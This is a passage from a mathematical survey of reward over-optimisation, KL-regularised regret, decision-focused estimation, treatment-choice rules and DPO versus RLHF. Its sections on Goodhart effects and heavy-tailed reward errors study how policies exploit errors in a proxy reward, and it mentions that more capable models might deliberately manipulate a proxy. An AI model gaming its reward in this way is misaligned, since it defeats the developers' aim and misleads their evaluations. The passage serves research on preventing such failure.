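With p = 0.01, the ceiling set by the data is 3.26σ for 10,000 comparisons and 4.45σ for 1,000,000, so a hundred times as much data raises it by 37%. The largest KL divergence worth allowing rises from 5.3 to 9.9. In best-of-n sampling, that corresponds to an increase from about 545 samples to about 54,000, so the useful number of samples grows in proportion to the number of comparisons.

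Aouad and colleagues also show that a learner can get fairly close to the ceiling. Raters compare every pair among about √(2M) responses once, which reveals the full ranking. The learner draws at most e^K of the suitable ones at random and picks the highest-ranked. Picking one of s responses adds at most log s to the KL divergence, so this stays within the budget of K. When K and the data are both large, the gain is about σ√(2 min{K, log(p√(2M))}). If raters make mistakes at the rates the Bradley-Terry model predicts, ranking responses by their share of wins achieves the same gain in the limit.

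For very large M, the two data ceilings differ by a factor of √2, but at realistic sizes the gap can be wider. With p = 0.01 and a million comparisons, the ceilings are 2.3σ and 4.45σ. With the same p and 10,000 comparisons, the raters would rank only 141 responses. One or two of these would suit a typical prompt, and the guarantee does not apply.

The theorem explains the rise in Gao and colleagues' curves, but not the fall. The construction uses an ideal proxy, which scores each response by its expected gold reward given the comparisons. Any policy's expected gold reward then equals its expected proxy reward, so optimising the proxy with a larger KL budget can never lower expected gold reward. The gain levels off once the policy has used all the information in the comparisons. For gold reward to fall, the proxy must be overconfident about responses on which there is little data, which is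 the error that Smith and Winkler's prior corrects.

### Testing the law

For the experiment, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The largest dataset had 300 comparisons for each of 1,000 prompts. They removed prompts to make smaller datasets, the smallest with 600 comparisons in total. They then drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached for any n.

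A straight line in √(log M) explained 97–99% of the variation in this peak when the labels were free of noise, and about 95–96% when they followed the Bradley-Terry model. In the noisy data, a third of the labels differed from the noiseless ones. Replacing best-of-n with a soft policy over the same 8,192 responses gave nearly the same results. For the smallest proxy without noise, the alternatives compare as follows:

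| Peak gain assumed linear in | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 99.2% |
| log M | 99.0% |
| √M | 80.3% |
| M | 57.1% |

The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They distinguish √(log M) from log M much less clearly, because the two are almost linear functions of each other over this range. √(log M) fitted significantly better for the two larger proxies without label noise, while log M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. Each fitted line had a free slope and intercept, so the experiment did not test the predicted height of the ceiling or measure p.

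The peaks also somewhat overstate what developers can achieve in practice, because Aouad and colleagues found the best n for each proxy by checking the gold reward, which a developer cannot do.

### Why regularised regret falls faster

The ceiling rises slowly because most new comparisons add new responses, and the best of many normal draws improves only slightly as the number of draws grows. If the set of responses is fixed, more data makes the estimates for those responses more accurate, so the relevant measure is how fast regret falls.

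Suppose there are two responses and the learner's estimate of their reward gap is wrong by δ. If the true gap is slightly smaller than δ, the error can reverse the estimated ranking, so a greedy policy chooses the worse response and its regret is almost δ. The same error changes a soft policy's probabilities only slightly. Its regularised regret is β times the KL divergence from it to the soft policy for the true rewards, which is at most δ²/(8β). With β = 1 and δ = 0.1, the greedy policy's regret can be almost 0.1, while the soft policy's regularised regret is at most 0.00125. Halving δ halves the greedy policy's maximum regret and divides the soft policy's bound by four.

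Since δ is typically of order 1/√n, plain regret falls as 1/√n and regularised regret as 1/(βn). The plain rate applies to the worst gap for each n, which is about 1/√n, large enough to matter but too small to detect from the data. For a fixed gap, the greedy policy's expected regret falls exponentially in n, as in the earlier example with 3 and 25 comparisons.

Regularised regret also compares the learner only with the best soft policy, whose performance is easy to match closely when regularisation is strong. In a one-step problem with rewards between 0 and 1, even the reference policy, trained on no preference data, has a regularised regret of at most 1/(8β), or 0.0125 for β = 10.

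### Choosing β

Someone who cares only about plain reward can still use a soft policy, and the fast rate helps to show how soft it should be. Suppose every estimated reward is wrong by at most ε, and let π̂ be the soft policy for the estimate. By the same reasoning as for two responses, its regularised regret is at most ε²/(2β). Adding this to the earlier limit on the cost of a KL penalty gives, for the best response a*,

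plain regret ≤ β log(1/π_ref(a*)) + ε²/(2β).

The first term is the regret from using a soft policy, and the second is the regret from estimation error. If ε² = c/n, the second term is c/(2βn). Let L = log(1/π_ref(a*)). The total is smallest at β = √(c/(2nL)), where it equals √(2cL/n). When β is chosen to minimise regret in plain reward, the fast rate is lost and regret again falls as 1/√n.

For example, if the reference gives the best response one time in a thousand and ε = 0.1, the best β is 0.027 and the bound is 0.37. Four times as much data halves both. The greedy policy's bound of 2ε is lower, at 0.2, so a soft policy has no advantage here. The argument for a soft policy depends on errors being uneven, small for responses the reference often gives and large for others.

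Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, prove a bound for this case. They study soft best-of-N, which draws N responses from the reference and then chooses among them at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(r̂/β). Ordinary best-of-N is the limit as β goes to zero. Their bound on plain regret has three terms:

- the reward error, multiplied by a factor that grows when the reference rarely gives the truly best response or the proxy's favourite;
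- a term for the limited number of samples, which vanishes as N grows;
- β log(1/π_ref(a*)), the same cost of softness as above.

The measure of reward error in the first term also depends on β. For large β it is close to the average squared error under the reference, and as β shrinks it approaches the largest squared error for any response. A smaller β reduces the third term but makes the first more sensitive to rare mistakes.

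Smoothing also limits how far the policy can move from the reference policy. With rewards between 0 and 1, N = 1,000 and β = 0.5, the KL divergence is at most 2.0, while ordinary best-of-1,000 can reach 5.9. In an experiment with a language model as the judge, Aminian and colleagues found that a weak reward model made ordinary best-of-N worse at large N, and that smoothing reduced this effect.

### Where the fast rate ends

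Recent lower bounds show that no cleverer method can avoid the slow rate when regularisation is weak. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* gives an argument that covers both regimes at once. Suppose the better of two actions leads by Δ, but the data cannot show which one it is. Whatever the learner does, its regularised regrets in the two possible cases add up to at least

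2β log cosh(Δ/(2β)).

This is about Δ²/(4β) when Δ is much smaller than β, and about Δ when Δ is much larger. Since n observations cannot reliably reveal a gap of about 1/√n, the regret is at least of order 1/(βn) in the first case and 1/√n in the second.

For tasks with several steps, the same paper considers a learner that knows the rewards and samples the dynamics. With S states, A actions and an effective horizon of H = 1/(1 − γ), the number of samples needed for a regularised regret of ε is of order

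SAH³/(ε max{ε, β}),

up to logarithms and for small enough ε. Even a learner that chooses each sample in light of the previous ones cannot improve on this. With β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, regularisation reduces the number of samples tenfold. The advantage ends when β falls to ε. Someone who wants plain reward within ε of the optimum needs a smaller β than that, such as the one Cen and colleagues choose.

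Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, prove matching upper and lower bounds for one-step problems with a fixed dataset of noisy rewards. With S prompts, A responses per prompt, and C the largest ratio of the optimal policy's probabilities to the reference's, the regularised regret is of order

SAC/(βn) if β is above √(SAC/n), and √(SAC/n) if it is below,

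apart from logarithms. Suppose SAC = 400 and n = 40,000, so that the regimes meet at β = 0.1. Ignoring constants, the regret is 0.05 at β = 0.2 and 0.1 at β = 0.01. Four times as much data reduces the first to 0.0125 and the second only to 0.05.

Which problems are hard depends on the strength of regularisation. With strong regularisation, the optimal policy gives every response some probability, so the learner has to estimate all the rewards, and each mistake adds to the regret. With weak regularisation, Ji and colleagues use problems in which a third of the responses are equally good and the rest slightly worse. The learner only has to find one good response, but the two groups are hard to tell apart from the data.

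*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the plug-in soft policy achieves the fast rate with comparison data, even without pessimism. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a soft policy gives any response at most exp(1/β) times as often as the reference does, which limits how much it can exploit a rare mistake. But this protection weakens quickly as β falls. The number of comparisons in the guarantee grows in proportion to (6/β) exp(2/β + 1), a factor of about 120 for β = 1 and 80 billion for β = 0.1.

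In *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) study a penalty that reverses the usual KL divergence. This penalty, KL(π_ref ‖ π), mainly punishes a policy for dropping responses that the reference gives. They find the same fast rate and the same return to the slow rate when regularisation is weak.

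These results imply a different schedule for β than Aouad and colleagues' law does. In the regret bound, the best β falls as 1/√n. In the normal model, if the learner knew the rewards exactly, a soft policy would use up a KL budget of K at β = σ/√(2K). With K matched to the data, this β falls only from 0.31σ at 10,000 comparisons to 0.22σ at 1,000,000. The schedules differ because the regret bound assumes that the error for every response shrinks as data accumulate, whereas in the normal model most responses remain unseen. The slower schedule therefore seems better for open-ended text, where almost every response is new, and the faster one for a short list of options that raters compare repeatedly.

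### Over-optimisation that more data cures

Write the estimated reward as V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. If X is independent of V and both are normally distributed, optimising the estimate raises the true reward by

√(2K) × Var(V)/√(Var(V) + Var(X)).

With a KL divergence of 8, and a standard deviation of 1 for both the true reward and the error X, the estimated reward rises by 5.7 and the true reward by 2.8. Without any error, the true reward would rise by 4. If more data halve the standard deviation of X, it rises by 3.6. The true reward rises less than the estimate, but further optimisation always increases it.

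Gao and colleagues point out that independent normal noise therefore cannot explain why their gold reward fell. They suspect that the policy produced responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the proxy learns to favour length, but answers may get worse beyond a certain length.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* likewise suggests that the errors depend on the true reward. This can make the true reward rise and then fall as optimisation increases. For example, suppose true rewards follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The learner estimates the reward of every response exactly, except those with a true reward below −0.5, whose estimates have a normal error with standard deviation 2. If the learner keeps only responses with an estimated reward above 1, their average true reward is 0.96. Above 2 it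 is 0.84, and above 3 it is about −0.2, worse than choosing at random, because most estimates that high come from bad responses with large positive errors.

More comparisons would fix this if they included the bad responses that the learner overrates. Comparisons of typical responses from the reference may contain few such responses, so developers often collect new comparisons from the partly trained policy. Gao and colleagues calculate that if developers retrain the proxy k times at equal distances during training, the gold reward rises by a further b d log k. This calculation assumes that the fitted constants stay the same and that distances add up, so it can hold only for moderate k.

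### When the error has a heavy tail

A KL penalty does not prevent a policy from exploiting some reward errors, whatever the value of β. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that if the estimated reward has a heavy tail under the reference policy, policies can have arbitrarily high estimated reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

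Suppose the reference policy gives a response with an estimated reward above x with probability 1/x³, for x above 1. The estimated reward then exceeds 10,000 once in a trillion responses. A policy that exceeds 10,000 once in a thousand responses, and otherwise behaves like the reference, has an expected estimated reward about 15 higher, with a KL divergence of only 0.02. If estimated rewards were normally distributed, the same divergence could raise their mean by at most 0.2 standard deviations. If the true reward has a light tail, its mean hardly changes, because the policy behaves like the reference 99.9% of the time. A larger KL penalty β does not help, because the policy can always shift probability to rarer responses with more extreme errors.

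Collecting more comparisons of ordinary responses doesn't help either, because even a billion would probably not include any response from this tail. The remedy is to change the reward estimate, for example by capping it. But a cap causes its own error if the true reward has a heavy tail. *Catastrophic Goodhart* gives the example of a trading program that would start to ignore very large gains and losses.

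With light tails and independent errors, by contrast, a soft policy works well. It multiplies each response's probability by exp(V/β) × exp(X/β), so the true reward V has the same distribution as if the learner had optimised V alone with the same β. *Catastrophic Goodhart* concludes that if V has no upper limit, its expected value grows without limit as β goes to zero. This conclusion requires tails that fall faster than every exponential, a slightly stronger condition than the theorem assumes.

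Tests on two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, mostly suggested light tails. The rewards of 16,000 responses from a chat model looked roughly normally distributed. A search for token sequences with extreme rewards also found none worth exploiting. A policy that produced the best sequence 1% of the time would have gained less than 0.03 in expected reward, at a KL divergence of 13. These tests measured the reward, not its error, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences. Even with a heavy tail, training might not find the harmful policies, since the theorem shows only that they exist.

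### What a synthetic gold reward leaves out

In both sets of scaling experiments, the labels came from the same model that later judged the policy, so the experiments cannot measure any difference between the labels and what people want. If a gold model had learned from the earlier 60–40 vote, for example, the gold reward would rise with more data while people became worse off. Gao and colleagues name this mismatch, the second source of over-optimisation, as the main limitation of their work.

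The simulated raters were also unusually easy to model. They either always chose the response with the higher gold reward or followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and they had no hidden context or lapses of attention. The gold and proxy models may make some of the same mistakes, since both are language models with similar training. A policy that exploits a shared mistake scores well on both, so the measured peak may come later than it would with human judges.

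Gao and colleagues thought their GPT-3-series models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that the fitted curves might not hold for more capable models. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work. Until someone runs those tests, the √(log M) law describes how quickly a policy can approach the judgement of whoever supplies the labels.

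## Should an estimator be fitted for accuracy or for the decision it informs?

A maximum likelihood estimate does not depend on what it will be used for. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) illustrates the problem with a choice between two routes. One route always costs 1, and the other's cost depends on conditions such as the weather, summarised by a number x between 0 and 8. A least-squares fit predicts the second route's cost well overall, but a traveller who relies on it switches routes at x = 4, when the right point is about x = 1. Another fit has larger errors overall but leads the traveller to switch at the right point.

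A learner could instead choose the estimate whose resulting decisions would have turned out best. Whether this is better depends on how wrong the model is and how much data there is. The theory is clearest for decisions whose outcomes the learner can observe, but the same trade-off arises in preference learning.

### Three ways to use the same data

Suppose a decision w has a cost c(w, z) that depends on an uncertain quantity z, and the learner has seen n past values of z. Regret is now measured in expected cost. The learner also has a model, a family of distributions P_θ, and w_θ is the best decision if P_θ is true. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, compare three methods:

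- The likelihood method fits θ by maximum likelihood, then takes the decision w_θ.
- The integrated method picks the θ whose decision w_θ would have had the lowest average cost on the past data, then takes that decision.
- The direct method ignores the model and takes whichever decision would have had the lowest average cost on the past data.

Suppose a shop orders two products every day. Each unit of unmet demand costs 5 and each unsold unit costs 1, as in the simulations by Elmachtoub and colleagues. The best order for each product covers demand on five days out of six. In the shop's model, demand for both products is normal with the same unknown mean θ and a standard deviation of 20, so the best order of each is θ + 19.3. The true mean is 100.

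The likelihood method averages the past demands for both products and adds 19.3. The integrated method must also order the same amount of each product, because the model assumes equal orders. It chooses the amount that covers five-sixths of the past demands, counting both products together. The direct method chooses a separate amount for each product, which covers five-sixths of that product's past demands.

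If the model is right, the expected daily regret in large samples is about 15/n for the likelihood method, 33/n for the integrated method and 67/n for the direct method. After 100 days, these are 0.15, 0.33 and 0.67, compared with a cost of 60 a day for perfect orders. The integrated method does worse than the likelihood method because it uses only whether each demand was above or below the order, not by how much. The direct method also ignores that the two products have the same mean.

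### Why likelihood wins when the model is right

Elmachtoub and colleagues prove that this order holds for smooth problems in general. Let θ₀ be the true parameter and H the matrix of second derivatives of the expected cost of w_θ at θ₀. The expected cost is flat at its minimum, so for small errors

regret ≈ ½ (θ̂ − θ₀)ᵀ H (θ̂ − θ₀).

The error in θ̂ is of order 1/√n for both methods that use the model, so their regret is of order 1/n. The direct method's regret has the same rate, so the three methods differ only in their constants. The likelihood method has the smallest constant because maximum likelihood has the smallest possible error in large samples, by the Cramér–Rao bound on the precision of estimators.

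The result covers the whole distribution of regret as well as its average. For any level t, the limiting probability that n times the regret exceeds t is lowest for the likelihood method and highest for the direct method. The integrated and direct methods tie if the model has as many free parameters as there are decisions, as it would if the shop sold only one product.

### Why the order reverses when the model is wrong

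Now suppose that demand for the second product really has a standard deviation of 40. The best orders are then 119.3 and 138.7. The likelihood method still estimates the mean correctly, so it converges to orders of 119.3 for each product, far too low for the second. The integrated method converges to 127.3 for each, the best compromise if the two orders must be equal. The direct method converges to the best orders.

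| Method | Right model, 100 days | Right model, unlimited data | Wrong model, 100 days | Wrong model, unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.15 | 0 | 8.4 | 8.1 |
| Integrated | 0.33 | 0 | 5.2 | 4.7 |
| Direct | 0.67 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

When the model is wrong, the likelihood method converges to the distribution in the family that is closest to the true one in KL divergence, while the integrated method converges to the one whose decision has the lowest expected cost. With unlimited data, the integrated method therefore has no more regret than the likelihood method. The direct method can choose any decision, so its regret goes to zero.

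Elmachtoub and colleagues also simulated a shop with five products and between 10 and 50 observations of demand. At every sample size they tried, the likelihood method did best when the model was right and worst when the model had the wrong standard deviations.

A wrong model can still lead to good decisions. In the shop, the likelihood method needs only the level that covers demand five days in six, so an error elsewhere in the demand distribution may do no harm. *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (Lan, Liao and colleagues, 2025) proves that a small modelling error has a negligible effect if it looks almost like a change in θ. For example, multiplying a standard normal density by 1 + tz, with negative values set to zero, gives a non-normal distribution. When t is small, this distribution is almost the same as a normal distribution with mean t, and the likelihood method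 adjusts the mean accordingly.

The shop could also use a better model that estimates each product's mean and standard deviation separately. The likelihood method then has an expected regret of about 66/n, compared with 100/n for the direct method.

### When the model is nearly right

Few models are exactly right, so the more practical question is how wrong a model can be before the order changes. Suppose the second product's standard deviation is 22, while the shop's model still has 20. The large-sample formulas then give these expected regrets:

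| Days of data | Likelihood | Integrated | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 400 | 0.172 | 0.154 | 0.175 |
| 2,000 | 0.139 | 0.084 | 0.035 |

The likelihood method is best for about the first 290 days, the integrated method from then until about day 520, and the direct method after that. For about the first 230 days, the likelihood method does better with this slightly wrong model than with the correct model, which estimates two means and two standard deviations. Elmachtoub and colleagues similarly caution that a small, wrong model may be preferable when a correct one needs many parameters.

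Lan and colleagues analyse this trade-off by treating the modelling error as if it shrinks as n grows. This lets them compare a small modelling error with sampling error, which is of order 1/√n. The likelihood method is best when the modelling error is much smaller than the sampling error, and the direct method is best when it is much larger. When the two errors are of similar size, the likelihood method has the lowest variance, the direct method has the lowest bias, and the integrated method is between them on both. Any of the three may then have the lowest regret. In their simulated stocking problems of this kind, the integrated method did best.

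*Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) compares the likelihood and integrated methods at a finite sample size n. It splits each method's regret into a constant, a term of order 1/√n and a term of order 1/n. The integrated method has a "double benefit" because its constant is never larger than the likelihood method's and its 1/√n term is zero. That term is zero because the method converges to a point where the expected cost is flat. The likelihood method may converge to a point where the expected cost is sloped, so a small estimation error can raise or lower its regret. In the example with a standard deviation of 40, this makes its regret after 100 days vary around 8.4 with a standard deviation of about 2.

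The likelihood method can still have the smaller 1/n term if the model is nearly right. In that case, Elmachtoub and colleagues show that it is less likely than the integrated method to have a very large regret, up to an error in their bound. They establish no general order for regrets only slightly above the integrated method's constant. The error vanishes as n grows, but part of it is proportional to q^(9/4)/√n for a model with q parameters. Ignoring constants, this part falls below 1 only after about 32,000 observations when q is 10. A bound on a probability is uninformative when its error is above 1, so for models with many parameters the result is more useful as an explanation than as a guide to choosing a method.

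### Choosing from a list

In the stocking problem, a slightly wrong estimate leads to a slightly wrong order, but when a greedy policy picks from a list, a small error can change which option it picks. Hu, Kallus and Mao (2022) studied problems like this, where the cost is linear in the unknown quantities. According to *Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization* (2026), they showed that if the model is right and near-ties between options are rare, fitting for accuracy can converge at a faster rate than fitting for the decision, not just with a smaller constant. *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize* (2026) takes this to suggest that fitting for the decision is mainly useful when the model is wrong.

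Fitting for the decision is also computationally harder in these problems. As θ changes, the average cost stays constant until the choice switches, then jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and cannot guide training. Liu describes several smoother substitutes for the true cost, but optimising a substitute may not find the parameter that gives the best decisions. Fitting for the decision may therefore lose some of the advantage it has when the model is wrong.

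### Minimax regret for treatment choice

Econometricians face a similar problem when they use experimental data to decide who should get a treatment, such as a drug or job training. *Identification and Inference for Welfare Gains without Unconfoundedness* (2022) calls Manski's 2004 paper, *Statistical treatment rules for heterogeneous populations*, the seminal work. Manski judged rules for choosing treatments by their expected regret at the actual sample size rather than by how they would perform with unlimited data.

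Expected regret depends on the treatment's unknown effect, so a rule that does well for one effect may do badly for another. *Shrinkage Methods for Treatment Choice* (2022) defines the minimax regret criterion as selecting the rule whose largest possible regret is smallest.

Suppose an experiment gives a normally distributed estimate of the average effect τ, with standard error s. If the planner treats everyone when the estimate is positive and no one otherwise, the expected regret is

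|τ| Φ(−|τ|/s),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The maximum is 0.17s, when the effect is about 0.75s in either direction, large enough to matter but hard to detect. No rule has a lower maximum. If the effect were equally likely to be 0.75s or −0.75s, following the sign of the estimate would be the best the planner could do, and the expected regret would still be 0.17s.

Many planners instead adopt a treatment only if its effect is statistically significant. With the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors, the maximum regret is 1.03s, six times as high, because this rule often rejects treatments that work. The rule makes sense only for someone who considers harm much worse than a missed benefit of the same size.

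Deciding separately for each group raises the maximum regret. Suppose outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, and half of 100 people received the treatment. Then the standard error s is 0.2, and a single decision for everyone has a maximum regret of 0.034. If the planner instead decides separately for 25 groups of four, the standard error in each group is 1 and the maximum regret is 0.17. Separate decisions could still be better if the effect differs greatly between groups, because the single decision's regret is measured only against policies that treat everyone alike.

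### Empirical welfare maximisation

Kitagawa and Tetenov proposed a version of the direct method for this problem in 2018. Their method, empirical welfare maximisation, starts with a class of policies, such as all rules that treat people below some age. It then chooses the policy with the highest estimated average outcome,

Ŵ(π) = (1/n) Σ Yᵢ 1{Aᵢ = π(Xᵢ)} / e(Aᵢ | Xᵢ).

Here Xᵢ is what the planner knows about person i, Aᵢ is the treatment they received, Yᵢ is their outcome, and e is the probability that the experiment assigned that treatment. The indicator 1{…} keeps only people whose treatment matches the policy. Dividing by e makes up for the people left out, so each policy's estimate is right on average without a model of how outcomes depend on X.

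Hoeffding's inequality bounds regret for a finite class of policies. Suppose outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and a coin toss assigned each treatment, so each term in the sum lies between 0 and 2. With 1,000 policies and 10,000 people, there is a 95% chance that every estimate is within 0.046 of the policy's true value. In that case, the chosen policy's regret is at most 0.092 by the earlier regret inequality.

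Kitagawa and Tetenov extend this to infinite classes with a finite VC dimension v, the largest number of people to whom the class can assign treatments in every possible combination. For the age rules, v = 1, because no such rule can treat the older of two people but not the younger. They assume that outcomes are bounded, that the assignment probabilities are known and not too close to zero, and that assignment was random among people with the same X. The expected regret is then at most of order √(v/n). *Welfare Analysis via Marginal Treatment Effects* (2020) adapts their assumptions to another setting and proves that the worst-case regret of any rule based on data cannot fall faster than 1/√n.

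*Model Selection for Treatment Choice* (2016) notes that, with a finite sample, the chosen policy can depend on how the analyst codes the outcome. Suppose coin tosses assign the treatment to 52 of 100 people. Adding 100 to everyone's outcome should not affect the decision, but it adds 104 to the estimated welfare of treating everyone and only 96 to that of treating no one. Kitagawa and Tetenov suggest subtracting the average outcome first, which prevents an analyst from manipulating the result this way.

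### Why regret is measured within the class

These bounds compare the chosen policy with the best one in the class, not with the best policy overall. Planners often have to limit the class. A benefits office may need a rule that staff can apply by hand, or the law may forbid the use of certain characteristics. A policy that breaks these limits is not a useful standard, even if it would perform better. In the earlier example with two prompts, the best policy that cannot tell them apart would have a regret of 0.5 against the unrestricted optimum, however much data was available.

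Without a limit on the class, the method also fails statistically. If everyone in the sample has different characteristics and all outcomes are positive, the policy that gives each person the treatment they already received has the highest estimated welfare, even though it contains no information about which treatment works. Elmachtoub and colleagues describe the same problem in the stocking example when orders depend on features such as the weather. The direct method can match every past day's demand exactly and still order any amount on a new day.

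A larger policy class may contain a better policy, but the best one is harder to find from limited data. *Model Selection for Treatment Choice* therefore subtracts a penalty for complexity from the estimated welfare and uses the result to help choose the class.

### When the assignment probabilities are unknown

Outside experiments, the analyst usually has to estimate the assignment probabilities, and errors in them can bias the estimated welfare and slow the rate. Athey and Wager address this in *Policy Learning With Observational Data* (2021) by combining estimated probabilities ê with a model m̂ of expected outcomes. For each person and each treatment a, they compute the doubly robust score

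Γᵢ(a) = m̂(Xᵢ, a) + 1{Aᵢ = a} (Yᵢ − m̂(Xᵢ, a)) / ê(a | Xᵢ).

They then choose the policy in the class with the highest average score. The score is the model's predicted outcome, corrected using the observed outcome. Its average error is (m̂ − m)(1 − e/ê), where m̂ and ê are estimates of the expected outcome m and the probability e of taking the action. The score is therefore right on average if either estimate is right.

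For example, suppose the expected outcome is 1 but the model predicts 1.2, and the assignment probability is 0.5 but is estimated as 0.55. The model alone overestimates the outcome by 0.2, and weighting alone underestimates it by 0.09. The doubly robust score overestimates it by only 0.018.

Because the two errors multiply, each only needs to fall faster than n^(−1/4), as with the earlier debiased confidence intervals. Under such conditions, Athey and Wager obtain a regret of order √(v/n), the same rate as when the assignment probabilities are known. The outcome model can therefore be somewhat wrong in any finite sample without determining which policy the method selects.

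The basic version of the method still requires X to include everything that affected both a person's treatment and their outcome. If doctors gave a drug mainly to patients who looked healthier, and nobody recorded how patients looked, the drug will seem better than it is, no matter how many records the planner has.

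## Is it better to learn a reward first or a policy directly?

A planner with recorded outcomes can estimate what any policy would have earned, but someone training a language model on comparisons cannot, because raters say only which of two responses they prefer. The two common methods therefore both fit a model of the raters' choices by maximum likelihood. Two-stage RLHF fits a reward, then searches for a policy that scores well on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, fits the policy itself to the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Although both are called direct, DPO fits a policy by maximum likelihood, while the direct method in the stocking problem picks the decision with the best record.

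### Writing a reward as a policy

For a prompt x, let y⁺ be the response that the rater preferred and y⁻ the one the rater rejected, and let σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The first stage of RLHF minimises the average of

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

over the comparisons. The second stage maximises the KL-regularised value under the fitted reward.

DPO uses the Gibbs formula for the optimum of that second stage. Solving the formula for the reward gives

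r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts their rewards. What remains is a loss that contains only the policy:

−log σ(β log(π(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − β log(π(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x))).

The quantity β log(π/π_ref) is the policy's implicit reward.

Suppose the reference policy produces A and B equally often, and A wins 731 of 1,000 comparisons. RLHF first estimates a reward gap of 1 between them, then trains a policy that makes A exp(1/β) times as likely as B. DPO reaches the same ratio, (731/269)^(1/β), in one step. With β = 1, A is 2.7 times as likely as B under either method, and with β = 0.5 it is 7.4 times as likely.

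The two methods can also agree on finite data. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that exact optimisation gives the same policy under both methods on any dataset if the reward class consists of exactly the implicit rewards of the policy class. If the objective includes a reference policy, they also assume that the policy class contains the policy that minimises DPO's loss over all policies. With unlimited data, the shared policy is also optimal, provided that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, the classes are rich enough and the comparisons identify the reward differences.

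DPO and RLHF can differ in how they handle responses that nobody compared. If the data compare only A with B, DPO's loss has no term for C. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example in which a policy that never gives B minimises DPO's loss however it divides the remaining probability between A and C, while RLHF always gives A. RLHF would avoid C in this way if the reference policy never gave C, because the KL penalty in RLHF's second stage would then rule it out. If the reference policy sometimes gives C, RLHF has the same problem as DPO, because the fitted reward for C is arbitrary.

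### When one of the classes is too small

Real reward models and policies often differ in size. Shi and colleagues mention a well-known OpenAI system from 2022 with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and a policy of 175 billion. They compare the two methods under unlimited data and exact optimisation, judging each policy by its regularised value under r*. There are four cases:

| | Reward class contains r* | Reward class lacks r* |
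|---|---|---|
| **Policy class contains the optimum** | Both methods find it | DPO finds it; RLHF may not |
| **Policy class lacks the optimum** | RLHF finds the best available policy; DPO may not | Either method may be better |

When only the reward class is too small, DPO can do better than RLHF. In the earlier example, the learned reward could depend only on a response's length. A and C were equally long, so the best fit gave all three responses the same reward. RLHF with that reward leaves a uniform reference policy unchanged, with a regularised value of 0. If DPO's policy can give the three responses any probabilities, it reaches the optimal regularised value, which is 0.31 with β = 1.

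*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example of a policy class that is too small, which can be adapted to the same three responses. Suppose the policy has a single adjustable number t and gives A, B and C with probabilities proportional to exp(t), exp(−t) and 1. At t = 0 it is the uniform reference policy. C's probability always lies between those of A and B, so the policy can never make C, the worst response, the least likely. With β = 1 and the correct reward, RLHF gives t = 0.995, which has a regularised value of 0.15. If raters compare all three pairs equally often, DPO gives t = 0.43, with a regularised value of 0.11. DPO fits t so that the implicit rewards best predict the comparisons, and that t need not have the highest regularised value.

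Collecting new comparisons during training does not always help. In online DPO, raters compare responses drawn from the current policy or from policies related to it. Shi and colleagues study a sampler called PILAF, which sometimes draws both responses from the current policy and otherwise draws one from a version pushed further from the reference and the other from a version pulled back towards it. When the policy class is rich enough and the implicit rewards are already nearly right, following the gradient of this online loss is almost the same as increasing the regularised value. But Shi and colleagues also construct a problem with a restricted policy class in which online DPO does no better than ordinary DPO, and worse than RLHF.

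If both classes are too small but can express the same rewards, the two methods again give the same result. In the example, a reward model limited to rewards of t, −t and 0 would fit the same t as DPO, and the second stage would return the same policy. Online DPO can do better than both in this case. If one class can express more rewards than the other, Shi and colleagues find problems where RLHF does better and problems where DPO does better, whichever class is larger. A more expressive class fits the comparisons at least as well, but a better fit can produce a worse policy, as in the earlier table of likelihood against regret.

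Shi and colleagues tested these cases on GPT-2-large, a 774-million-parameter language model, and used a harmlessness-scoring model as the true reward. They restricted the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last layers. RLHF did better than online DPO when it had the exact reward and the policy was restricted. Online DPO did better when only the reward model was restricted, and also when both were. Shi and colleagues attribute the result with both restricted to a particularly weak reward model. Freezing layers only roughly approximates a small model class, and in the cases with a strong reward model, RLHF was given the true reward, which real developers don't have.

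### DPO as a projection

Gopalan and colleagues describe DPO as projecting the true reward onto the rewards that its policy class can express. With unlimited data, DPO, like any Bradley-Terry fit, finds the reward in its class that most closely matches the raters' choice probabilities. If the true reward is outside the class, the closest match depends on which pairs the raters compare.

The policy with one adjustable number shows how much the mix of comparisons can matter. In this table β = 1, and the data are unlimited even for the rarer pairs.

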